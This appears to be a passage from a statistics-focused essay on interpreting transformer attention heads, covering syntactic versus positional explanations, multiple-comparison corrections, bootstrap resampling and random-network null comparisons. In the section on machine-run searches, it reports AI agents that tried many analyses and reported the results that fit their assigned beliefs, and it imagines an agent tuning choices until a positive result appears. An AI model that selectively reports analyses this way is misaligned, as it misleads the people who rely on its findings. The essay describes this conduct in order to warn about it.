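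$$-\log_2 \frac{\text{attention to the subject}}{\text{attention to the subject} + \text{attention to the other noun phrase}}$$

The score is 0 if the other noun phrase gets no attention and 1 if the two phrases get equal amounts. The average scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, which corresponds to the subject getting only about 51% to 57% of the two phrases' combined attention.

But Lin and colleagues averaged the attention of all 12 heads in a layer before computing the score, then averaged the scores over layers. Suppose one head gives the subject 0.90 of its attention and the other noun nothing, while the other 11 heads in its layer give each noun 0.05. The score for that layer is 0.46. If the other 11 layers score 1, the overall average is still 0.96. A head that attends almost entirely to the subject could therefore exist in a model with the scores they found.

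Their comparison between sentences is more informative. Changing "dog" to "dogs", so that it no longer agrees with "does", lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.93. Both words are in the same position, so position can't explain the drop. The drop is small, though, and a head could produce it by matching singular nouns with singular verbs wherever they are in the sentence.

### Why local and syntactic heads overlap

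Pande and colleagues measured how often syntactic heads are also local, meaning that they favour tokens close to the current one. They used their sieve bias score to assign roles to the heads of BERT models fine-tuned on four tasks. Depending on the task, between 42.1% and 88.8% of the syntactic heads were also local, with an average of 70.9%. Across heads, the local and syntactic scores had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.85.

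Heads for subjects often overlapped with heads that attend to following tokens, and heads for objects with heads that attend to preceding tokens. Word order explains much of this overlap, because an English subject usually comes before its verb and an object after it.

The 70.9% of syntactic heads that also count as positional could be following grammar or only position. If most objects stand within two words of their verbs, even a head that matches verbs with their objects perfectly will favour nearby tokens. Only sentences where the two explanations predict high attention in different cells can show which is right.

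### Sentences that separate the explanations

Suppose a head attends from "sleeps" to "dog" in "The dog sleeps". The head may link verbs to subjects, but at least four simpler rules would produce the same attention. The table shows where "sleeps" should attend under each rule as the sentence changes.

| Sentence | Preceding word | Nearest earlier noun | First noun | Noun that agrees in number | Subject |
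|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog sleeps | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| The dog often sleeps | often | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| The dog near the cats often sleeps | often | cats | dog | dog | dog |
| Near the cats the dog often sleeps | often | dog | cats | dog | dog |
| The dog near the cat often sleeps | often | cat | dog | dog or cat | dog |

The second sentence changes the distance, which rules out a preceding-token head. The third adds a distractor noun, and the fourth moves that noun to the front. In the last sentence both nouns are singular, so number agreement no longer identifies the subject.

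Suppose a head picks the subject in 95%, 94%, 8%, 93% and 7% of sentences built on these five patterns. It fails exactly where another noun comes between subject and verb, so it is a nearest-noun head. In ordinary text where nine in ten sentences have no such noun, it would still pick the subject about 86% of the time. If the subject came directly before the verb in half of the sentences, the preceding-word rule would score only 50%, and the head would convincingly appear to follow grammar. An inspector should therefore report accuracy for each pattern separately and use many different words in each.

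A head might also rely on meaning, since "dog" and "sleeps" commonly go together. In "The idea near the dog often sleeps", a head that links such words should attend from "sleeps" to "dog", while a subject head should still attend to "idea". Absurd combinations of real words work better for this test than invented words like "dax", which the tokenizer may split into pieces. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work on recurrent networks, an older type of language model, which argued that these networks' ability to handle agreement went beyond familiar word combinations. Nobody seems to have published a test of individual attention heads on nonsense sentences.

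A left-to-right model has to predict "sleeps" or "sleep" while it processes "often", before the verb appears. A head that supplies the subject's number for this prediction must attend from "often" to "dog", which have no direct grammatical link. That would count as a mistake in a dependency score, so the inspector should check the row for the word before the verb as well as the verb's own row.

### Current left-to-right models and other languages

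In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) adapted the scoring of Clark and colleagues to GPT-2 and Pythia. These left-to-right models have only one weight for each pair of words, so a head's guess for a given word is the word that shares the largest weight with it. They found the best head for each grammatical relation and averaged the accuracies of these heads. In Pythia, this average jumped after about half a billion tokens of training, and scores on BLiMP, a test of English grammar, rose soon afterwards.

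Aoyama and Wilcox also trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty on attention between words and their parents. These models did worse on BLiMP, which suggests that this attention matters for grammar. But many parents are neighbours, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words, and the paper gives no fixed-offset baseline for its scores. The same concern applies to *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026), which uses a similar score for links that involve words such as "the".

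*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) describes some heads that attend strongly from the verb to a subject such as "Alice", others that spread their attention over all earlier words, and later layers that mostly attend to the first token. The paper calls this analysis inconclusive. If a sentence begins with "Alice", a head that attends to the subject would look the same as an attention sink on the first token. Adding a phrase before the subject would distinguish the two.

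The strongest recent evidence comes from Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They gave Pythia models phrases such as "The key to the cabinet" and replaced the outputs of individual components to see which determined the choice between "is" and "are". In the fully trained Pythia 1B, one attention head and 18 neurons accounted for most of the effect. The subject was always the second token in these phrases, so a head that always attended to the second token could have had the same effect. But the same components worked in sentences with relative clauses and in sentences from Wikipedia, where the subject's position varies.

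Yao and colleagues also found that two other heads controlled agreement early in training, when the model was already 99% accurate. A syntactic head found in one version of a model may therefore play a different role in a later one. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that agreement mostly involved units outside attention, in the part of each layer that processes tokens separately. Attention units were more prominent for links that tend to span longer distances. A model can thus handle agreement well without a head that looks like a subject-verb head.

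*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar et al., 2026) studied 29 languages in five families of left-to-right models, looking for the heads with the largest effect on the verb form. These heads gave the subject pronoun an average of 0.288 of their attention in languages where the verb changes with its subject, and 0.177 in languages where it doesn't. Every prompt ended with the pronoun, directly before the verb, so the test can't distinguish a head that follows the subject from one that attends to nearby words. The difference between the languages suggests that position is not the whole explanation, but the study included only four languages without such verb changes and selected the heads separately for each language.

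The review *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) describes the existence of heads for specific syntactic relations as "amply shown". That seems right for objects and determiners in BERT, but it is less clear for current models because the evidence is uneven. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers and found that BERT and its variants accounted for 58% of the results, that English dominated, and that only 19% of the studies intervened in the model. Clark and colleagues compared BERT's heads with the best fixed offset for each relation. Nobody seems to have published that comparison for a large current model, let alone a comparison with a rule such as "the nearest verb".

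## How many patterns chance alone would produce

Clark and colleagues picked the best of 144 heads for each grammatical relation, and Li and colleagues kept a pattern if any of 144 heads scored high enough. The more heads and rules someone tries, the more likely one is to fit by luck. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. In 2009, brain-imaging researchers used a dead salmon to argue that studies should correct for this problem, and the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) refers to their work.

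Suppose a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is nothing to find. Ten independent tests then have a 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, chance of giving no false alarm. As Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and Insights*, point out, that leaves a chance of about 40% that at least one test is wrong. For *m* independent tests that each give a false alarm with probability *p*, the chance is

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

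The average number of false alarms is simply *m* × *p*, whether or not the tests are independent.

### The arithmetic of one inspection

For example, a rule might require a head to score more than three standard deviations above the average head. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a head has a 0.00135 probability of passing by chance. The table shows the effect of trying several rules on all 144 heads of the smaller BERT.

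| Rules tried | Chance that at least one head passes by luck | Average number of lucky passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 1.9 |
| 50 | More than 0.99 | 9.7 |

Scoring more texts doesn't lower these numbers. Over thousands of articles, each head's score is very precise, so a head that passes does score that high. But heads differ for many reasons, and a head may score high on a rule that has nothing to do with what it does.

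The second kind of accident comes from looking at too few texts. Suppose a head has no real pattern, but something that looks like one turns up in 30% of texts. The chance that it appears in all five texts an inspector reads is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. An inspector who checks 36 heads for ten possible patterns each makes 360 comparisons, and should expect about 0.9 accidental patterns that appear in all five texts. The chance of at least one is 58%.

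This estimate depends heavily on how strict the inspector is. Someone who accepts a pattern that appears in four of the five texts should expect about 11 accidental patterns. The estimate also depends on the 30% figure, which is a guess. At 10%, there would be almost no accidental patterns, and at 50% there would be about 11, even if the inspector requires a pattern to appear in all five texts.

### Where the assumptions fail

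Scores on attention rules are often skewed, because most heads show little of any given pattern and a few show it strongly. In an exponential distribution, which has many low scores and a long tail of high ones, 1.8% of heads score more than three standard deviations above the mean. Among 144 heads, the probability that at least one would exceed that threshold on a single rule is 0.93. Some heads in the tail may really follow the rule, but a score above the threshold isn't enough to identify them.

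Heads also resemble one another. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that found redundant attention patterns in BERT. If the 12 heads in each layer always had the same score, there would be only 12 independent chances for a lucky pass, and the probability of at least one would fall from 0.18 to 0.016. The average number of lucky passes would stay at 0.19, because whenever one head passed, all 12 in its layer would. An inspector who sees the same pattern in 12 heads of one layer may therefore count one piece of evidence 12 times.

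The tokens of one text aren't independent either, since they share a topic, a style and many repeated words. If the scores of any two tokens in a text have a correlation of ρ, then *n* tokens carry as much information about the average as this many independent ones:

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If attention-map rows from the same text have a correlation of 0.05, a 500-token text carries as much information as about 19 independent rows. Five such texts produce 2,500 rows but carry as much information as about 96 independent ones.

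### The tries nobody counts

All of these calculations require the number of comparisons, which is the hardest number to get. Within seconds, someone looking at a map can check for a diagonal, a link between names and a link to the verb, but they will remember only the pattern that seemed to fit.

In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (2018), Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues measured how often people are wrong when they explore data by eye. They gave 28 students a charting tool and made-up data about shoppers or sleepers, and asked them to write down any reliable observations they could make in 15 minutes. The researchers had generated the data themselves, so they knew which observations were true.

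More than 60% of the 155 observations were false. Students were wrong 74% of the time on average when they reported a pattern, but almost always right when they reported that there was none.

The researchers and the student then watched recordings of each session, including the student's eye movements, to find comparisons the student had made but not reported. They found 620, or four for every reported observation. When they tested the reported observations on the same data and corrected only for those, 11% of the patterns that passed were false. When they also corrected for the unreported comparisons, or tested the observations on new data, about 5% or 6% were false.

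The 60% figure doesn't carry over to attention maps. In the shopping data, the researchers had linked six of the 66 possible pairs of 12 attributes, so most relationships a student could have named were false. Sarma and colleagues also object that the students had no reason to be cautious, since there was no penalty for a wrong observation, and that the charts didn't show how uncertain the averages were.

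In their own experiment, Sarma and colleagues showed people 12, 16 or 20 charts at a time, asked which sales regions were profitable, and paid them according to their decisions. People who saw only the raw data points did worse than a statistical test with no correction. Those who saw confidence intervals or probability curves did better than that test but worse than a corrected one. An ordinary heatmap is closer to the raw points, because it doesn't show how much a cell would vary from text to text.

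If inspectors of attention maps also make four unreported comparisons for every one they report, then they have tried 15 ideas by the time they report three patterns. With 36 heads, five texts and the 30% assumption, 15 ideas would give 1.3 accidental patterns, compared with 0.26 for three ideas. The ratio may well be different for maps, but inspectors could measure it by counting every idea they try, including the ones they drop after a few seconds.

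### Fixing the rule and scoring it on new text

The easiest remedy is to write down the rule, the head, the score and the cut-off before scoring anything, which can reduce a search to a single test. If the inspector saw the pattern in one particular head and tests only that head, the chance of it passing the three-standard-deviation rule by luck is 0.13%. If any of the 144 heads may pass, the chance is 18%, and a head in which nobody had seen the pattern may appear to confirm the rule.

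The inspector should then score the rule on texts that weren't used to find it. Suppose all 144 heads have a true score of 0.20, but scores measured on the inspected texts have a standard error of 0.02. The best head will appear to score about 0.25. On new texts it will usually score around 0.20, because it ranked first only through chance error on the inspected texts.

New texts also remove most of the accidental patterns from the five-text inspection. Requiring a pattern to appear in all of another five texts would reduce the expected number of accidental patterns from 0.9 to about 0.002. However, a real pattern that appears in 95% of texts would pass this test only 77% of the time. A better test uses 20 new texts and requires the pattern to appear in at least 15. An accidental pattern would pass about 0.004% of the time, and the real one would pass more than 99.9% of the time.

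Li and colleagues scored their patterns on a validation set of 13,368 articles, which included the five they had inspected. The text was therefore not entirely new, but five articles can hardly affect the average.

Writing the rule down and using new text solve different problems. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) distinguishes selection, where someone tries many analyses and reports the best, from leakage, where the test data has already shaped what is being tested. Fixing the analysis in advance or correcting for the number of tries helps against selection, but correction doesn't fix leakage. Fixing that requires independent data. An inspector who corrects for 1,440 tests but runs them on the five texts that suggested the rule therefore still has a leakage problem.

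### Correcting for the number of tests

When the purpose of a study is to search all heads, the simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is nothing to find. For one rule tested on 144 heads, a head's *p*-value must be no higher than 0.05/144, or 0.00035. If scores are normally distributed, the head must score at least 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. For ten rules, the limit is 0.000035, or 4.0 standard deviations.

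*The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) applied the first of these limits, Bonferroni's correction, in a search for heads in the smallest GPT-2 that check whether a word has occurred before. Four heads passed. Further controls showed that one of them attended strongly to all of the earlier text, not just the repeated words, so the paper reclassified it. The first description of the head was wrong even though its high score was not due to chance, which is all that Bonferroni's correction guards against.

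The paper also compared the four heads' average score with the averages of 10,000 random groups of four, and no random group scored as high. This means little if the researchers chose the four because they scored high. There are about 17 million ways to pick four heads out of 144, so the top four would nearly always beat 10,000 random groups, even if every score were noise.

A fair comparison with chance has to repeat the researchers' selection on every random trial. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) did this for four heads of Gemma 4 31B that stood out when the researchers removed heads one at a time. All four ranked in the top 38 of 192 heads on a score for copying text. Four heads picked at random would all rank that high with probability 0.0013. But the researchers could also have used either of two other scores or a different cut-off, so they shuffled the scores among the heads 10,000 times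 and picked the most favourable combination of score and cut-off after each shuffle. This raised the probability to 0.0133, which is still below 0.05. A fifth head also stood out on removal but ranked only 114th for copying. Counting it as a miss raises the original 0.0013 to 0.006, before allowing for the other scores and cut-offs.

Bonferroni's correction limits the chance of even one false finding, so it misses many real ones when there are thousands of tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the average share of false findings among those it keeps. In the procedure described in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the researcher sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *j*-th with a limit of *j* × 0.05/*m*. The largest *p*-value within its limit passes, and so do all the smaller ones. The table shows the six smallest of ten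 made-up *p*-values.

| Rank | *p*-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.005 | 0.030 |

Without correction, the first five *p*-values would pass. Bonferroni keeps two and Benjamini-Hochberg keeps four. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the third, even though it is above its own limit, because the fourth is within its limit. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation, but not for every kind of dependence between heads.

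*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used this type of correction to look for heads that attend to words that clarify an ambiguous word's meaning. It tested every head at every training checkpoint, after subtracting the head's general attention to preceding words. In a 410-million-parameter model, 11 heads passed. The subtraction probably mattered as much as the correction, because without the subtraction an ordinary preceding-token head would have passed easily.

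Benjamini-Hochberg suits a shortlist of heads for further study, where a few mistakes do little harm, but Bonferroni is safer for a claim about one named head. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) recommends reporting the plain estimate with a Bonferroni-corrected interval, so readers can see how much uncertainty the search adds. Both corrections depend on counting every test.

### Resampling whole texts

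A score also needs a margin of error that accounts for the similarity of tokens within a text. Inspectors usually compute it with the bootstrap. If there are 200 texts, the inspector draws 200 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They compute the average score of this new set, then repeat this several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of these averages is the margin of error.

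The bootstrap should resample whole texts rather than single tokens. Suppose a head scores 0.90, 0.20, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.20 on five texts of 400 tokens each, for an average of 0.34. If the scores of single tokens have a standard deviation of about 0.4, treating all 2,000 tokens as independent gives an interval of 0.32 to 0.36, which makes the average look precise. Resampling the five texts gives a much wider interval, 0.18 to 0.62, because the average depends heavily on the one text that scored 0.90. Even this interval is only a rough guide, since five texts are too few for a reliable bootstrap.

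When comparing two heads, the inspector should use the same resampled texts for both and look at the difference between their scores, because this cancels out the effect of texts that are easy for both heads.

### What the test of Pande and colleagues establishes

Pande and colleagues wrote that no earlier study had formally tested whether a head's role is consistent across texts. They give a head a role if its average sieve bias score is above 3, using a one-sided *z*-test to check how many standard errors the average lies above that threshold. The test uses one score for each of 1,000 texts, which was a good choice because counting tokens would give false precision.

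They showed one head whose average was high enough for a role but whose scores varied too widely to pass the test. Suppose a head averages 3.2 with a standard deviation of 10. With 1,000 texts, the standard error is 0.32, so the average is only 0.6 standard errors above 3 and the head fails. With 10,000 texts, the standard error would be 0.1 and the same head would pass. The test therefore rules out only averages that are too uncertain.

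The paper doesn't mention a correction for the number of tests. With 144 heads, four tasks and four broad roles, there were about 2,300 tests. If every true average were exactly 3, about 115 heads would get a role by chance.

The missing correction probably made little difference. A head whose true average is exactly 3 has a 90% chance of a *p*-value between 0.05 and 0.95, but only 1.8% of all the *p*-values were in that range. So at most about 2% of the tests, or some 46, can have involved a true average that close to 3. A 5% error rate on those tests would produce about two false roles.

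A bigger concern is that Pande and colleagues based the threshold on the average of the same scores they then tested. They could have avoided this by setting the threshold on half of the texts and testing on the other half.

A significant result in their study therefore means that a head's average ratio is very likely above 3 on texts like those of one task. It doesn't mean that the head shows the pattern in most texts. It also doesn't show which rule the head follows, because they tested each role separately and a head could pass the tests for several. In the model for one task, a head in layer 7 had eight of the nine narrower roles.

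### A simulated threshold for induction heads

Simulation can also show what chance alone would produce. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) needed it in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* for models trained on very short texts. They computed each head's induction score on a sequence of random tokens followed by a copy of itself. When only four tokens are visible, a head that attends evenly gives each one a quarter of its attention, so a fairly high score may not be evidence of induction.

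They therefore simulated heads with random attention, drawing the weights from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes every way of dividing a total of 1 among the tokens equally likely. They set the threshold at the score that this random attention exceeds only 1% of the time.

| Context length of the model | Score needed to count as above chance | Weight that one token in a single random row exceeds 1% of the time |
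|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 8 tokens | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 16 tokens | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The last column, which is not from the paper, uses the fact that under this distribution, a given token in a row of *k* tokens gets more than a fraction *t* of the attention with probability (1 − *t*)*ᵏ*⁻¹. The published thresholds are lower, presumably because the induction score averages several rows, which partly evens out chance variation. Aoyama and colleagues concluded that models with these three context lengths had not formed induction heads.

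Their negative result seems safe, since a stricter threshold would only have strengthened it. Others should be careful about reusing the thresholds, though, because a stricter one could overturn a claim to have found an induction head. The models had 16 heads, and the researchers reported the score of the best one. If each head has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold by luck, the best of 16 has about a 15% chance.

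Real heads also don't divide their attention at random. With a context of four tokens, the test sequence is two tokens repeated, such as A B A B. The token that followed the first A is B, which is also directly before the second A. A head that puts all its attention on the preceding token would therefore score 1.0, far above 0.72, without being an induction head. Simulating random attention shows only what a head with no preference could score, so a high score could still come from a head with a preference other than induction.

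### When a machine does the searching

AI systems can now try far more rules than a person could, because each further analysis takes almost no extra work. If one tried 1,000 rules on 144 heads, about 190 head-and-rule pairs would pass the three-standard-deviation test by luck. Bonferroni's correction would raise the threshold to about 5.0 standard deviations. Kamitani and Shirakawa make the general argument with the same formula as for ordinary tests. If one analysis in 50 looks convincing when there is nothing to find, then 20 analyses give a 33% chance of at least one convincing result, and about 35 give an even chance.

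Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents the same data on disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They gave the agents opposite beliefs, stated in a short paragraph, but told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and then chose one to report. This took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

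Agents with opposite beliefs tended to report results that fitted their beliefs. Their results were almost the same in the first round, but the results diverged as the agents chose what to try next, and the final choice widened the gap. On the immigration question, a smaller gap remained even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any relationship. Reviewers could seldom tell from the reports that anything was wrong. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, and most of the human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40.

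Such differences can come from choices about how to test a hypothesis as well as from beliefs. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents built on four language models each chose how to test the same hypothesis. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), the agents' conclusions varied about as much as those of human research teams given the same data.

None of these experiments used attention maps, but the same thing could easily happen with them. An agent asked to find out whether a head tracks subjects can keep changing the parser, the way word pieces are handled, the cut-off and the texts until it gets a positive result. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) warns that an AI assistant leaves no record of what it tried unless the analyst arranges for one.

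But with such a record, an AI search is easier to check than a human one. Miao and colleagues logged every model their agents tried and used the log to judge reported results. Their *m*-value is the probability that a reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. Building the log for the immigration question cost about $100 and yielded more than 4,000 analyses that passed review. The *m*-value depends on which analyses the agents try, but rebuilding the log with a different AI system gave very similar rankings.

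An inspector could do the same for a head by having agents score every reasonable wording of a rule on the same new texts. If "attends to the subject" scores 0.60 with the published wording and between 0.20 and 0.35 with nearly all the others, much of the result depends on the wording.

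## Comparing with maps that should contain no pattern

Calculating how often chance would produce a pattern requires assumptions about how heads' scores vary. A null comparison relies less on such assumptions. The inspector runs the same analysis on a model or text that should lack the pattern. If a similar pattern appears anyway, the original finding is weak evidence that the model learned it.

### The dead salmon and the random network

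*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time, run without correcting for the number of tests, found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond.

The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case where an analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its main example is a BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the token vectors in each layer, and looked for components of these averages that correlated with whether the review was positive. Some components did correlate at the 0.05 significance level. A probe trained on the averages also predicted the sentiment to some extent.

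A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss. A random network still passes on some information about its input words, and words like "terrible" reveal the sentiment. When the researchers compared a trained BERT with 100 random ones, every trained layer did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The researchers caution that the other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already in the token vectors.

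The paper distinguishes four types of failure, all of which can occur with attention maps.

| Failure | Example with attention maps | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A score based on five texts, or the best of 144 heads without a correction | More texts, resampling, corrections |
| Misspecification | Even the best rule accounts for only a tenth of a head's attention | Reporting how much the rule leaves out |
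| Non-identifiability | "Attends to the subject" and "attends to the nearest noun" fit equally well | Texts on which the two rules disagree |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | Accuracy on grammatical links presented as proof that the model uses grammar | Null comparisons, interventions |

The researchers consider non-identifiability the deepest problem, and null comparisons do little to solve it. The HeadVis head that attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" would probably have shown a stronger pattern than any random network, however an inspector interpreted it.

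To turn a null comparison into a test, the inspector computes a score *T* for the trained model and for *B* random ones. The *p*-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random models with } T_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B+1}$$

The added 1s count the trained model as one of the draws. If there were no pattern to find, the trained model's score would be equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 scores. The smallest possible *p*-value is therefore 1/(*B* + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 random models and 0.0099 for 100.

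Suppose the best of a model's 144 heads finds the verb for 60% of objects. The inspector creates 99 random networks, takes the best head of each, and finds that two of them also reach 60%. The *p*-value is then 3/100, or 0.03. Taking the best head each time accounts for the search over heads. Testing each head separately with Bonferroni's correction would require at least 2,879 random networks, because the smallest possible *p*-value with *B* networks is 1/(*B* + 1), and this could be no higher than 0.05/144.

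### What each comparison can rule out

A null comparison is only as informative as the null is similar to the real case. Each version below removes something different.

| Null | Misreading it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Crediting training with a pattern that comes from the architecture | Learned but simple patterns, such as attention sinks |
| Trained token vectors, other weights random | Crediting the heads with a pattern that comes from the token vectors | Simple patterns that the heads learned |
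| Random tokens | Taking a positional pattern for a response to content | Which property of real text the head needs |
| Same words in random order | Taking links between particular words for grammar | Whether a pattern that disappears was due to grammar or position |
| Parse taken from another sentence | Taking a common distance for grammar | Rules such as "the nearest verb" |

A network with random weights usually has almost uniform attention maps. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, drew most of their weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, which is a common choice. If a head with such weights reads vectors of 768 entries with a typical size of 1, its scaled scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.3. In a row of 64 tokens, the largest attention weight would then be about 0.03, compared with 0.016 for uniform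 attention. Almost any trained head with a sharp map will look very different, even if it is only an attention sink.

A fairer null gives the random weights the same spread as the trained ones. Elhelo and Geva did this for value-output matrices because their method might have been picking up similarities between token vectors instead of what heads do. In GPT-2 XL, the method labelled 5 of 1,200 random matrices as implementing a relation, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. In the other five models, it labelled none of the random matrices that way.

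So chance probably explains few of their labels. But the random matrices also differed from the trained ones in rank. A trained head in GPT-2 XL uses 64-dimensional vectors, so its value-output matrix has a rank of at most 64, while a matrix of independent random entries has full rank. Drawing the query and key matrices separately could avoid this problem when adapting the null to attention maps.

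One random network isn't enough for comparison, because it can have consistent biases. In its first layer, the attention score for two tokens depends only on the tokens and their positions, so a slight bias toward one word will recur across texts.

Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, had a similar problem with a different kind of grid, in which each cell showed how much fine-tuning a model on one example changed its behaviour on another. An untrained RoBERTa-large produced vertical stripes, meaning that some examples were easier to influence than others. To test whether the stripes always fell on the same examples, Rozner and Shain initialised seven networks with different random seeds and calculated the average correlation between their grids. They then shuffled the columns 10,000 times. The shuffled grids were more alike than the real ones in 72% of cases, so there was no sign that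 the stripes were in the same places. Someone who looked at only one network could have mistaken its stripes for a property of the architecture or the examples.

**Trained token vectors.** A network that keeps its trained token vectors but has random weights elsewhere shows how much those vectors contribute. *Dead Salmons* used this null to test a Pythia 160M probe that predicts the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, and this fell to 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network, but much of the geographic information was already in the token vectors.

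The same could happen with attention. If the vectors for cities are similar, their keys will be similar even in a random head, so one that happens to favour "Paris" will tend to favour "Lyon" and "Rome" too. Someone inspecting its map might then wrongly conclude that the head had learned to attend to cities.

But a pattern in a network with random heads isn't always an accident. Zhong and Andreas trained only the token vectors, position vectors and output table of a two-layer transformer, and left everything in between random. In one task, the input listed pairs of markers and values and then repeated one marker, and the model had to give that marker's value. For example, the correct answer to "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b" was "2". The model's median accuracy over ten random starts was 100%.

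The maps looked much like those of a trained model. In the first layer, a head attended from each value to the marker before it, and in the second layer, a head attended from the final "b" to "2", as an induction head would. An induction-like map therefore doesn't prove that training shaped the head's own matrices. The random matrices don't make the pattern an illusion, though, because the model solved the task, using token vectors trained to suit those particular matrices. In the *Dead Salmons* null, by contrast, the token vectors came from a model with different layers, so they had not been trained to suit the random ones.

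The inspector can also keep the trained model and replace the text with random tokens. Katzy and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from StarCoder2's vocabulary. Few recognisable structures appeared, although one diagonal pattern closely resembled a pattern from real code. The squares seen in the code maps were missing, so they suggest that squares may be a strong sign of meaningful computation.

This suggestion is reasonable, but the control doesn't establish it, because random tokens lack brackets, indentation and repetition as well as meaning. If a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, 256 random tokens will contain only about 0.65 matching pairs on average, while Java code repeats brackets and variable names constantly. The squares may have disappeared because almost nothing was repeated. Shuffling the tokens of real files would preserve the repetition, and shuffling whole lines would also preserve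 the structure within each line.

Katzy and colleagues judged the difference by eye, showed five of the maps from random tokens, and gave no counts. Five maps are too few to show that a pattern is absent, since a pattern that occurs in 20% of maps would be missing from all five a third of the time. Their algorithm had already grouped the maps from random tokens with the others, so it should be easy to count how many fell into the groups with squares.

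Shuffling the words of a sentence removes its grammar but keeps its vocabulary. If "mice" was the object of "chased" in the original sentence, the inspector checks whether "mice" still attends to "chased" after shuffling. If it does so about as much as before, the head probably links the words by meaning or word class. If it doesn't, the head might depend on grammar or on position, because shuffling changes both. Shuffled text is also rare in training data, so the model's heads may behave oddly for that reason alone.

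**A parse from another sentence.** This null keeps the model, text and attention map the same and changes only the grammatical links used to score the map. For example, an inspector could score a map of "The cat chased small mice" using the links from "She gave the dog water", where the first word depends on the second, the third on the fourth, and the fourth and fifth both on the second.

| Head | Links found with the right parse | Links found with the borrowed parse |
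|---|---|---|
| Always attends to the next word | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Always attends to the grammatical parent | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

If the inspector swaps parses among many sentences of the same length, using each parse once, the total score of the next-word head does not change, because the number of links that point to the next word stays the same. The score of a head that follows grammar falls, but so does the score of a head that attends to the nearest verb, since verbs are in different places in different sentences. To rule out the possibility that a head is only attending to the nearest verb, the inspector has to borrow parses from sentences with verbs in the same positions.

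### Null maps while exploring

*Dead Salmons* says its framework is "not meant for exploratory work", which generates hypotheses rather than testing them. An inspector looking through maps for ideas therefore doesn't need a *p*-value for each one, but does need one to claim that a head has a pattern.

Finding a pattern and ruling out chance are hard to separate when one person looks at a map and is immediately convinced. The blog post *exploratory data analysis and confirmatory data analysis are the same thing* (2025) argues that graphs and *p*-values are both ways of checking a model. On this view, an inspector who finds a map striking is already comparing it with an idea of what an ordinary map looks like. That seems right, and the inspector's idea may be wrong, so it is useful to look at null maps early.

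*Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) proposes an exercise called the Rorschach, after the inkblot test. An analyst looks at a series of plots of data without structure and reports what they see. The real plot may be mixed in, which gives the analyst a reason to stay alert. *Graphical inference for infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with nine histograms of people's accuracy on different tasks. Some seem to have clear peaks, but all nine come from a distribution in which every accuracy is equally likely.

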